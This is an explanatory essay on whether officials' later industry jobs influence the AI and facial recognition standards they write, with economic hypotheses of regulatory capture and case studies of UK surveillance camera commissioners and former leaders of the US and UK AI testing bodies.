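# Do regulators' later industry jobs affect the AI standards they write?

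## How AI standards are written and why a later job might matter

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction. For example, a bank supervisor might join a bank, or a company lawyer might take a post at the agency that used to investigate her clients. Critics worry that officials who hope for industry jobs will go easy on the industry while in office, then use their contacts and inside knowledge to help their new employers. Defenders answer that regulators need people who understand the business they oversee, and that few specialists would enter public service if it kept them from working in industry afterward.

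The critics' worry rests on the idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler described it in 1971, according to an overview of the research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Capture and the revolving door can each easily occur without the other. An official can change jobs without having done the new employer any favour, and an agency can drift towards an industry through lobbying or dependence on its expertise while nobody changes jobs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is prone to capture because the technology moves fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Campaigners see the job moves as part of the same problem. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026)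 describes the revolving door as one more tool AI companies use to obtain lax rules and government contracts.

### Who writes the standards

Many officials who work on AI write documents that other people use to judge AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement body inside the Commerce Department, uses the formal international definition of a standard in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024): "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A broader definition is more useful because officials also produce many documents that serve the same purpose but fall outside the formal one. Under the broader definition, a technical standard is a published specification or method, such as a test, a risk procedure or a code of practice, that someone can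 use to judge a system. Examples include a procedure for measuring how often a face-matching system confuses two people and a list of checks for a developer to run before releasing a model.

Most standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law relies on them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act depends on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete obligations, gives industry a substantial part in shaping both, and leaves providers wide discretion in how they comply.

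Different kinds of bodies write these documents. NIST is a government body, though its plan describes the federal government as one participant among many in a system that the private sector leads. Its AI testing arm began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to serve as industry's "primary point of contact". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) gives a critical account of this change. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The prospect of a later job is only one of the pressures on a body like this, and not obviously the strongest.

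A data protection authority, which enforces a country's law on personal data, writes guidance on how that law applies when, for example, a company trains a model on people's photographs. The authority can usually investigate the company too, so the same official may work on both the guidance and the case. A commissioner is a person whom a government appoints to oversee one practice, such as the public use of surveillance cameras, and may work mainly through a code of practice that they draft, revise or promote. In standards committees, company experts often hold most of the seats, as they do in Europe. A future job matters for the officials on these committees, but hardly for the company experts, because their present employers already have a stake in the text.

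### Where a future job could come in

A general rule is a standard, guideline or regulation that applies to a whole class of companies. If a regulator's hope of a later industry job influenced such a rule, the evidence might be a lower threshold, a convenient exemption, a test that most products already pass, or a topic that never reached the agenda.

An individual decision, such as a certification, approval or penalty, concerns one named company. A regulator who bent such a decision might approve a weak application or set too small a fine. Regulators have so far made fewer individual decisions about AI than about banking or medicine, but arrangements for judging particular companies are growing. In December 2026 the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under their non-binding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors,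 according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The job can also matter after the official has left, even if the official did the employer no favours while in office. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* notes the concern that former regulators will use inside knowledge to benefit a new employer. Investors seem to value such hires. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to their industry on the days they announced one, though the rise could reflect influence or ordinary expertise. Governments respond with a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving office during which a former official may not take certain jobs or contact former colleagues for an employer. This affects conduct in office only indirectly, by making the future job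 worth less.

### What employers might be paying for

Economists have proposed three explanations of how the prospect of a later job changes what an official does, and they differ mainly in what the employer is paying for.

The quid pro quo hypothesis, which some papers call the rent-seeking hypothesis, holds that officials go easy on firms that might hire them, even without a bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas a job can work as a reward if both sides know the industry's customs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of US patent examiners, note that a tacit understanding or a social norm leaves the same pattern in the data as a deal. If the hypothesis is right, officials should be more lenient towards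 likely employers than towards other firms, especially when those employers are recruiting. Fewer officials should also move to industry in periods of tough enforcement, since toughness would hurt their job prospects.

According to the human-capital hypothesis, officials who want industry jobs work harder and enforce more strictly to show their skill. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, trace this reasoning to two economic models from 1995. In Che's model, an official can invest in technical expertise or in connections, and chooses whichever employers value. Salant's model adds that strictness can signal competence. If the hypothesis is right, officials who leave should have tougher records than those who stay, and the gap should widen as the new job gets closer to the old work. For example, a lawyer who joins a firm that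 often defends clients against the agency should have been tougher than one who joins a firm that never does. deHaan and colleagues tested this on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Their results mostly favoured the human-capital hypothesis, with some signs of leniency.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) contrasts the quid pro quo hypothesis with regulatory schooling, in which officials favour complex rules because complexity raises the market value of knowing them. The harm under regulatory schooling comes from needlessly complex rules rather than lax ones. If the hypothesis is right, people should join agencies when regulation intensifies, to learn the new rules, and leave for industry at a high rate to profit from what they have learned. Public argument about AI gives this hypothesis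 less attention than the other two, which seems a mistake, because people who draft a standard are writing the rules whose complexity would make their own knowledge more valuable.

The schooling and human-capital accounts are hard to tell apart from strictness alone. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that regulators who move between the sectors oversee more rules, and more complex ones, and issue more enforcement actions than colleagues who do not. These regulators may like complexity, or agencies may give the hard portfolios to their most able staff. No single account fits every agency, either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent results, which look like capture, with a study of former congressional officials that favoured the human-capital account.

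A small example with invented numbers shows why the direction can flip. Suppose a job in industry pays 150,000 dollars a year more than the government post and lasts five years. Leaving out tax and interest, it is worth an extra 750,000 dollars. Suppose too that an official of ordinary strictness has a 10 per cent chance of an offer, and that leniency raises the chance to 12 per cent. The expected gain from leniency is the rise in the chance times the value of the job:

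0.02 × 750,000 = 15,000 dollars.

A 5 per cent risk of exposure would cancel that modest sum if exposure cost the official 300,000 dollars in lost career earnings. But leniency that follows an unspoken custom carries very little risk of exposure, which is why De Chiara and Schwarz's point about missing evidence matters so much.

The official's incentives change if employers want something different, even if the salary gap and the official's desire for money stay the same. A law firm with difficult cases may prefer the lawyer who used to win them, and a company facing an awkward standard may prefer the person who understands it best. If leniency lowers the chance of an offer from 10 to 8 per cent, the official loses an expected 15,000 dollars. If strict, expert work raises the chance from 10 to 13 per cent, the official gains an expected 22,500 dollars.

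A cooling-off period reduces the rewards for both leniency and strictness. If it cuts the five years in industry to four, the job is worth 600,000 dollars, and the reward falls to 12,000 dollars for leniency and 18,000 dollars for strictness. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose findings point towards capture, warn that preventing officials from moving to industry may keep talented people out of the agency and may remove a reason to work hard.

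### When the job did not cause the leniency

Suppose an investigator shows that officials who joined a company had earlier treated it kindly. The kindness may still owe nothing to the job.

One possibility is selection, in which companies hire lenient or pro-industry people because of views they already held. An official who sincerely believes that facial recognition prevents crime may write generous guidance on it and later work for a company that shares the belief. The official would have written the same guidance with no prospect of a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe a version of this in patents, where an examiner who likes Google might both approve its applications and go to work there. They think this risk is small in their own data because nearly all departing examiners join law firms, and people are less likely to have such preferences about law firms.

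Reverse causation is the other possibility. An examiner might approve several excellent applications from one firm on their merits, come to think well of the firm, and then apply for a job there. The firm may also come to think highly of an examiner who handled its work well. Fondness can distort judgement too. Chicago Booth describes research in which credit analysts rated municipal bonds from their home states more generously than other analysts did. Kimberly Cornaggia, one of the researchers, attributed this to happy memories of home.

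Evidence that points the other way is open to similar doubts. Able lawyers may win bigger penalties and also get more outside offers, without the prospect of a job influencing their work. deHaan and colleagues reply that if ability explained everything, the best lawyers who left should all have tougher records, but only those who went to firms specialising in SEC cases did. They could not rule out leniency in the choice of whom to charge, because the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates but does not charge.

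A waiting period should reduce leniency if the prospect of an industry job causes it, but if companies merely hire officials who already agree with them, a waiting period delays some hires without changing the standard.

### Why a general rule hides more than a decision

Research on patent examiners shows what a good test needs. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They studied about a million applications, which the patent office assigns almost at random among the examiners in each specialist unit. This let them compare an examiner's treatment of a future employer with their treatment of other firms, and that employer's results under this examiner with its results under others. They used later citations as a rough check on whether the patents deserved approval.

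Almost none of this applies to a standard. NIST's plan drew on more than 65 comments about AI standards, then on listening sessions, contributions from other departments, 57 comments on a public draft and a discussion with a consortium of outside organisations. An editorial board then approved it. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) are listed as authors of a lightly edited later edition, but an outsider could not tell which contributors decided the wording of a given sentence.

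Having many people work on a standard also makes it harder for one of them to skew the text. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) found that staff work at the SEC is collaborative and passes through several levels of review, which greatly reduces the scope for individual favours. The paper saw more danger in agenda-setting by the people who lead the staff. In standards work, that means choosing what to standardise and when. NIST's plan, for instance, lists incident response among the topics ready for standards now, and techniques for explaining how AI systems reach their outputs among those that need much more groundwork. That sorting may well be right on the science, but an official who wanted to delay an unwelcome standard would also say that it needed more groundwork.

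A standard also applies to every company at once, so researchers can't compare how a drafter treated a later employer with how they treated its rivals, as the patent study did. Companies also have less reason to reward a lenient drafter, because their competitors share the benefit. But a lenient standard can please a whole industry of possible employers, and a test may favor one company's product in a way only a specialist would notice.

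It is also hard to know what the right standard would have been. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals. The effect of a finished standard is hard to isolate because companies that help write standards may differ from those that do not, and many products use several standards at once. Without a benchmark, it is hard to tell whether a short, flexible standard is a favour to industry or a sensible approach to a young technology, and whether a long, exacting one reflects care or the schooling motive. Since the hypotheses predict opposite faults, nearly any standard will fit one of them.

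Sometimes outsiders cannot read the text. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even in finance, where the records are much fuller, deHaan and colleagues could not study rule making, and Lucca and colleagues leave open whether the revolving door has made banking rules more complex.

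## Two British surveillance camera commissioners who joined facial recognition companies

Tony Porter and Fraser Sampson held the same British office, one after the other, and each left it to join a company that sells facial recognition. Porter had issued general guidance for every police force in England and Wales, whereas Sampson had made an individual decision to certify the company that later hired him. A freedom of information request made some of Sampson's emails with that company public. Few job moves in biometrics are this well documented, but the most important detail is missing from the records, which don't show when anyone first mentioned a job.

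### The Code and what a certificate meant

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 introduced regulation of surveillance cameras in public places in England and Wales. Under the Act, the Home Secretary issues a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, with 12 guiding principles meant to balance the need for cameras against people's right to privacy. The first version came into use in August 2013 and a revised one on 12 January 2022, according to *Surveillance camera code of practice a guide for local authorities*. Councils and police forces must have regard to the Code when they use cameras. Shops and private security companies can adopt it voluntarily.

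The commissioner encourages people to follow the Code, reviews how it works and advises ministers on changes. Brian Sims, a security journalist, noted when Sampson took office that the job did not include enforcing the Code or inspecting camera operators. The commissioner also did not control the final text, since the Home Office publishes the Code and either House of Parliament can block a new version. Commissioners could still press for changes, and in *Fraser Sampson's response to SC Code Revision*, Sampson (2021) described continuing discussions with the Home Office about the revised wording, in which Porter had taken part before him.

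As Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Porter had no power to punish anyone, so he offered certification instead. When he launched the scheme, he named two accredited bodies that could audit against the Code, the Security Systems and Alarms Inspection Board (SSAIB) and the National Security Inspectorate. A third, IQ Verify, joined later. After three years, Porter counted 60 certified organisations in *Raising standards through my certification scheme* (2018). By mid-2021 there were 103, and most of the newest were councils, according to Biometric Update's *UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner highlights best practice code certification*.

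The procedure appears in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Third Party Certification Guidance*. An operator filled in a self-assessment form and sent it to one of the three bodies, with documents such as its procedures manual and any privacy impact assessment available on request. There were then two routes:

- **Desktop certification.** The body checked the paperwork, asked for more if it needed to, and recommended the operator to the commissioner, who issued a certificate valid for one year. The office offered this route to organisations that knew they needed more time to comply fully.
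- **Full certification.** An auditor visited the control room and checked the system, cameras and procedures against the 12 principles. If the auditor found no serious failings, the commissioner issued a certificate valid for five years, with a yearly review.

The assessors did the checking, while the commissioner signed the certificates and could revoke them for serious or repeated breaches. The three bodies charged for their audits, which gave them a commercial reason to be lenient, unrelated to the commissioner's next job.

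A certificate meant that an accredited assessor had found one camera scheme, or its paperwork, consistent with the Code. The published procedure included no test of how often a face-matching system picks out the wrong person. A certificate also could not settle whether an operator was obeying data protection law, because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, decides that.

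Sampson's office had begun to expect that a data protection bill would abolish it, and it issued extension certificates that would expire when the bill took effect. The bill fell when the government called the 2024 election, so a few organisations held certificates with no end date. William Webster, by then the commissioner, closed the certification scheme in his *Letter to the third party certification certified bodies* (Webster, 2025). He was worried about the scheme's integrity because so much time had passed since the audits.

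### Porter's guidance and his move to Corsight AI

Porter was a senior police officer with a background in counter-terrorism before he became commissioner in March 2014. In November 2020, near the end of about seven years in the post, he issued *Facing the Camera* under his power to give advice about the Code. The 72-page document advises police forces on using facial recognition in public places to find people on a watchlist. In January 2021 Corsight AI, which had entered the facial recognition market the year before, announced that he was joining as chief privacy officer.

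Two months is a short gap, but the guidance had an obvious separate cause. In the Bridges case, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the High Court sided with the police and the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. Porter had taken part in the case and issued the guidance after it, as Price recounts in an interview with him. Police forces needed advice on what they could still lawfully do, and any commissioner would have been under pressure to provide it.

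In Biometric Update's *Ensuring facial recognition is ‘a force for good’*, Porter said Corsight had approached him because it wanted a privacy officer whose presence would show the public that it took its critics seriously. He promised to hold the sales and marketing teams' "feet to the fire". He also admitted that he was having to learn the technology in more detail than he had ever needed as a regulator, so Corsight was evidently not hiring him for engineering knowledge. Its chief executive, Rob Watts, said in Corsight AI's announcement that Porter's experience would keep the company compliant in every jurisdiction, and that he hoped Porter would continue what he had started as commissioner.

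Porter does not appear to have changed his views for a salary. In the same interview, he described himself as the only regulator who had consistently said that facial recognition would be used to benefit the public, and Thorpe, in *Tony Porter joins Corsight AI as Chief Privacy Officer*, said he had championed the technology while in office. Once at Corsight, he went further, calling it "a silver bullet in terms of societal benefit". A company looking for a credible advocate could have picked him for views he had expressed publicly for years.

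In February 2025 someone asked the office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for all emails between Porter and Corsight addresses from 14 October 2020 to 14 January 2021, a period that includes the publication of the guidance. The office held none, according to its response, *BSCC-FOI-0225-HD* (2025). Corsight did approach him somehow, perhaps by phone, through another address or an intermediary, or after he had left. The lack of emails is weak evidence that Corsight did not discuss the guidance with him through official channels while he was finishing it.

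It is also unclear how the guidance could have favoured Corsight. The company sells to police forces, so guidance that made them more comfortable about buying would have helped it, but would have helped every competitor too. Strict guidance might have suited Corsight just as well, since it was presenting itself as the supplier that takes compliance seriously. Porter was still its chief privacy officer in May 2025, when he spoke for the company in an announcement by BSI, the British standards body. By then he had worked there for more than four years, which is a long time to keep paying someone only as a reward.

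### Sampson and Facewatch, by date

Facewatch supplies UK shops with cameras that scan the faces of people entering and alert staff when a face matches a watchlist of suspected offenders. Subscribers share the watchlist, so someone reported by one shop can trigger an alert in another.

Sampson, a solicitor and former police officer, became commissioner on 1 March 2021. The post now combined the surveillance camera role with a separate one on police retention of DNA and fingerprints. He took it for two years while the government decided what to do with both roles. In January 2022 Biometric Update's *Sampson talks ethics with Facewatch as biometric privacy concerns resurface* reported that he had been in touch with Facewatch. At the time, Southern Co-op, a grocer using Facewatch's system in 35 stores, faced complaints about how clearly it told customers about the system, and critics objected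 to Facewatch's reliance on cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision.

Fraser Sampson's term was due to end around the start of March 2023. He accepted a short extension, which was to last until the bill abolishing his functions became law. On 16 March his office emailed Facewatch a letter about its certification and copied in staff at SSAIB, which had done the assessment.

Facewatch announced that it was the first facial recognition business to win "the official backing of the UK regulator" and had met all the Code's requirements after a detailed accreditation process. It described Sampson's office as the UK authority for biometric processing and CCTV, although the office could neither inspect nor enforce. Sampson contributed a statement praising the company's "excellent and most commendable commitment".

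The certificate was probably more modest than the publicity. It ran only until March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch gets UK Code of Practice certification for live retail facial recognition*. Desktop certificates last one year and full ones last five, which suggests that Facewatch took the desktop route. If so, SSAIB examined forms and documents, and the company was using a step intended for organisations that were not yet fully compliant. The guidance also required desktop applicants to be complying with data protection law already, and on 16 March the ICO was still investigating whether Facewatch was.

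On 1 August 2023 Sampson gave three months' notice. In *Notice of Resignation* (2023), he explained that he had always expected to be abroad for a long period late in the year, that the bill had slipped to spring 2024 at the earliest, and that he could find no practical way to continue beyond 1 November.

On 25 August, during the notice period, a Facewatch employee emailed Sampson to ask for a call, according to emails released by his successor, Eastaugh (2023). Facewatch wanted to discuss the ICO's draft guidance on biometric data, which was open for consultation, and offering to help the ICO write advice for retailers thinking of buying live facial recognition. Sampson replied about an hour later that his office would be submitting a formal response to the consultation and that "it will be useful to share thoughts". They then looked for a date in the next two weeks.

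This exchange is more relevant to how rules are written than the certificate is, though critics have focused on the certificate. The ICO's guidance would apply to every organisation that uses biometric data, and Facewatch asked to compare notes while Sampson's office was preparing its submission. Within ten weeks, the company appointed him to its board. Regulators often talk to companies during consultations, and the emails do not show whether the call took place. Anyone with both submissions could run a modest test by checking whether the commissioner's office took up arguments that only Facewatch had made.

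Sampson left office on 31 October. Company records list him as a Facewatch director from 1 November.

### The ICO's separate decision

The ICO investigated Facewatch under data protection law, with powers the commissioner lacked, and its initial findings were far harsher. In February 2022 it told the company it had breached rules on fairness, using data only for its stated purpose, how long to keep data, sensitive and criminal-record data, and children's rights. Facewatch made changes and provided further information over the rest of that year. On 28 March 2023, 12 days after the certification email, the ICO decided that no regulatory action was required and closed the case. Most of the company's promised changes are blacked out in the ICO's closing letter, *Facewatch Limited* (2023).

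Bonner (2023), the ICO's deputy commissioner for regulatory supervision, publicly described some of the changes Facewatch had agreed to make. The company would concentrate on repeat or serious offenders, appoint a data protection officer and keep vulnerable people off its watchlist. In May the ICO added a paragraph to his account, warning that the decision was not "a blanket approval of Facewatch" or of the technology.

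The ICO also examined Facewatch and let it carry on, but the Home Office had been pressing the ICO, so its decision may not be independent support for Sampson's. Chris Philp, the policing minister, met Facewatch on 8 March. Two days later a Home Office official warned the ICO that Philp would write to the Information Commissioner unless the ICO was about to do something "in Facewatch's favour". The Guardian's Mark Townsend reported the emails, and Techdirt's *UK Commissioner Who Pushed Controversial Facewatch Tech Leaves Post* quotes his report at length. The ICO said the messages had not changed the course of its investigation. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, said they raised serious questions about the ICO's leniency.

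Philp then tried to turn the result into a general rule, writing to Facewatch on 4 May that there was a strong case for the ICO to amend its published opinion on live facial recognition "to reflect the learning from your case". Facewatch sent the letter to Sampson, who forwarded it to two Home Office officials with the note "FYI". No one has suggested that Philp was seeking a job, and he said openly that he wanted to promote the technology.

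### What the two men disclosed

Big Brother Watch's Mark Johnson told the Guardian that officials must not "negotiate contracts with the very companies they scrutinise while still in post". Sampson replied that he received a formal approach from Facewatch only after his resignation letter of 1 August. He said he had told the Home Office and had taken "specific measures" to guard against a conflict of interest. "I am satisfied that no such conflict arose," he added.

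He did not say what the measures were. On his account, the approach came after the letter, and he started at Facewatch the day after leaving office, so the company almost certainly recruited him during his notice period. The word "formal" does not rule out earlier informal talks. If the approach came before 25 August, he was arranging to discuss a regulatory submission with a prospective employer.

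The released emails cannot settle this, because none of them refers to a job. The recruitment did happen, so it must have gone through a channel the release did not cover. Eastaugh's office said it held no correspondence from Sampson's personal email addresses or his work phone. Big Brother Watch objected that messages on a work phone are official records and asked for a review. The Home Office reviewed the search and found nothing more, according to Eastaugh (2023, *BSCC-FOI-1523-FG*).

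According to Biometric Update's *Former UK Biometrics Commissioner joins Facewatch in advisory role*, Sampson told the press that he had written about his plans to Jennifer Rubin, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, and that the department had set no conditions lasting beyond his term as commissioner. By that account, he informed the department about the job rather than asking whether it was acceptable. Campaigners urged the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised ministers and senior officials on jobs after government, to investigate. The Guardian understood that the committee was considering the matter. Neither Sampson nor Facewatch cited any advice from the committee when they defended his appointment, and Porter and Corsight mentioned none when they announced Porter's.

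The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, took a stricter view than the Home Office. Sampson sat on Plastow's advisory group, and on 23 November 2023 Plastow told its members, in Sampson's absence, that Sampson would be their next independent chair. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Minutes of Advisory Group* (2023) mention Sampson's new professorship at Sheffield Hallam University but not his Facewatch directorship, which was then three weeks old, so they leave it unclear whether Plastow knew about it. Soon afterwards Plastow removed Sampson from the group, and the commissioner's notice linked the removal to the Facewatch appointment.

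### Testing the hypotheses

The dates fit the quid pro quo hypothesis. When Sampson's office certified Facewatch, he knew his post was due to end, so he had more reason than most officials to think about what he would do next. The certificate was useful to the company, and he added praise the company could quote.

The hypothesis also predicts that an official will treat a likely employer better than other applicants, but the certification scheme offers almost no comparable cases to test this. Facewatch says it was the first facial recognition business to get the certificate, and most of the recent holders were councils running ordinary cameras. The office published a list of organisations that passed, which doesn't show how many applicants failed or had to make changes first. Patent researchers, by contrast, can compare an examiner's treatment of a future employer with hundreds of similar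 decisions.

Having the National Security Inspectorate or IQ Verify assess the same forms and documents without knowing the result would help more. If either had refused to recommend certification, SSAIB would be as suspect as Sampson, because it made the original recommendation. For the certificate to be a favour from Sampson, he would have had to influence SSAIB's assessment or approve a recommendation he should have rejected. No released document suggests that he did either. The second is more plausible, given the open ICO investigation, but a commissioner who routinely followed his assessors' recommendations would have approved the certificate even with no job in prospect.

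Political pressure is another possible explanation, and it fits the dates equally well. The commissioner's office was an arm's-length body of the Home Office, whose minister wanted facial recognition used more widely and whose officials were pressing the ICO that same week. No released email connects the certificate to either that pressure or the job.

Under the human-capital hypothesis, we would expect strictness towards the industry, but there is little evidence of it. Facewatch's chairman, Nick Fisher, said that the company had recruited Sampson to be a "critical friend", and Sampson said that the company had invited challenge and responded promptly. There is no public account of what he challenged. Around the time of the certificate, Facewatch's founder said that it was no longer installing Hikvision cameras. The 2022 discussions might have contributed to this change, but bad press would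 be enough to explain it.

Regulatory schooling fits Porter better than Sampson, because Watts wanted Porter to keep Corsight compliant, and the hypothesis assumes that employers hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. Both men also criticised the plan to abolish the commissioner's role, but they could have done so either because their expertise depended on it or because they sincerely thought it useful. When Sampson resigned, he told Computer Weekly (*Biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner resigns*) that scrapping the Code would deprive the police of the one legal instrument they could rely on when using technology such as facial recognition. Yet he still expected the Code to disappear when he joined Facewatch, so knowledge of it cannot have been the main thing he had to offer.

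Facewatch seems to have hired him for his reputation. Its announcement of the appointment stressed his international standing and the customer confidence he would reinforce. Seven months earlier, the certificate had also let the controversial company show shopkeepers that a respected official was satisfied with it. If Facewatch was paying for his reputation, it had reason to want a commissioner whom people thought independent, and an obvious favour from him would have made him less worth hiring.

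## Officials who left US and UK AI testing bodies for industry

Britain and the United States each run a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the companies that build them. Neither body can fine a developer or stop a release. A developer therefore has less to gain from a friendly tester than a bank has from a friendly supervisor, although a mild test report or an undemanding guideline would still help it. Several people who led this work have since left, and those who joined AI companies are easier to notice than those who did not.

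### What the testing bodies do

The American body is NIST's testing arm. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is better known by its next name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Part of its work is to help the rest of NIST write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

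The rest concerns particular companies. Under voluntary agreements, developers let the staff examine their models, often before release, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping people hack or make biological weapons. Developers hand over some models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the system could do without them (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations (Goldman, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). An evaluation, like an individual decision, concerns one named company, but it does not lead to an approval or refusal.

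NIST also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who argues abroad for lighter rules is following that instruction, whatever job they take next. A pro-industry position is therefore weaker evidence of a private motive at the centre than at an agency whose duty is to restrain the industry.

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI, its US counterpart, with more money. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and said it would no longer focus on issues such as bias (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as better connected, with findings that feed into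 regulation and a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The two estimates mostly agree once the loan that Transformer adds to CAISI's yearly 10 million dollars is taken into account.

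Both bodies need the companies' cooperation. No law entitles CAISI's staff to see an unreleased model, so a tester who embarrasses a developer might wait longer for access to its next model. Even staff who never intend to leave government therefore have a reason to be tactful, and tactful reports would look much like those the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts.

### Elizabeth Kelly and the first testing agreements

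Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director in February 2024. Kelly had advised the Biden White House on economic policy and, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, was a driving force behind the administration's domestic AI policy. During her year as director, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, Insurance Journal reported when she left in early February 2025. She later joined Anthropic as head of beneficial deployments, where Concordia says she works to ensure that AI benefits all humanity.

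Of the people who led these bodies, Kelly comes closest to the pattern critics fear, because she ran the institute when it made a testing agreement with Anthropic, which later hired her. The agreement was not obviously a favour, since Anthropic gained an outside check it could mention to customers and politicians, and the government gained access to models that it had no power to demand. Any favour would have to be in the terms, such as how early the testers saw a model, how long they had with it and what they could publish.

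The OpenAI agreement offers a rough comparison because it had the same year, director and purpose, but Kelly joined only Anthropic. Gentler terms for Anthropic would be a reason to investigate further. Identical terms would be some evidence against a favour, though she could have gone easy on both companies in the hope of an offer from either.

After Kelly left, the Trump administration kept the two agreements and updated them to reflect directives from Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the administration had fallen out badly with Anthropic and had good reason to end a deal that favoured the company. Officials who disliked both Kelly's old boss and her new employer evidently thought the arrangement useful to the government.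 However, the update may have changed the wording, so this doesn't settle whether the original terms were lenient.

The change of president explains why Kelly left the institute, but not why she chose Anthropic. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order under which Biden had set up the institute. Kelly was a Biden appointee who had served on his transition team and in the Obama White House. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, she praised the institute's staff and called its mission vital. She did not immediately respond to a request for comment on her exit. She had moved between government and industry before, having been an executive at United Income, a financial start-up that Capital One bought.

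The institute made its agreements in 2024, an election year, when any political appointee could see that the job might end in January. Fraser Sampson could likewise see his post ending when his office certified Facewatch. But every other political appointee in Washington was in the same position in 2024, and most of them were not dealing with AI companies.

Goldman suggests that hiring several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have contributed to Anthropic's bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. If a company hires former officials for their influence, that influence can become a liability when the other party wins.

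### Officials who did not join a developer

Laurie Locascio directed NIST while it set up the US AI Safety Institute. At the start of 2025 she left to head the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. ANSI doesn't sell AI, but its members include companies, so she moved closer to industry without joining a company whose AI NIST tested.

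NIST's plan for global engagement states that the private sector leads the American system. A director with the ANSI job in mind might have been tempted to leave more of AI standards to the private sector, but one with no interest in ANSI would have approved much the same sentence, because US law has directed federal agencies since the 1990s to prefer voluntary standards written outside government. The actual director was also a presidential appointee, and a new president usually brings in a new director.

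Elham Tabassi was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the Commerce Department describes as a voluntary tool for managing AI's risks to people, organisations and society. It is probably the best-known document that any of these officials wrote. The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no pass mark for AI systems. Tabassi became chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. On 30 January 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, announced that she would direct its work on AI, after more than 25 years in the civil service (Brookings, 2025).

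Tabassi went to a think tank. If she had gone to OpenAI instead, critics could have called the lack of pass marks in NIST's guidance the favour that earned her the job. The simpler explanation, which would be equally good in that case, is that NIST has no power to make companies do anything and writes its guidance accordingly.

Paul Christiano moved the other way, from industry to government. He had led OpenAI's work on model alignment, which means getting a model to do what its makers intend, and he became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Four others joined its leadership with him, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One was Mark Latonero, a listed author of the later edition of NIST's global plan. Transformer still described Christiano as head of AI safety in mid-2026, after the president had changed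 and the institute had been renamed. Raimondo had named seven leaders in all, including Kelly and Tabassi. At least one joined a company the institute tested, at least one went to a think tank, and Christiano stayed for at least two years. Seven people are too few to show a tendency, even if all their destinations were known.

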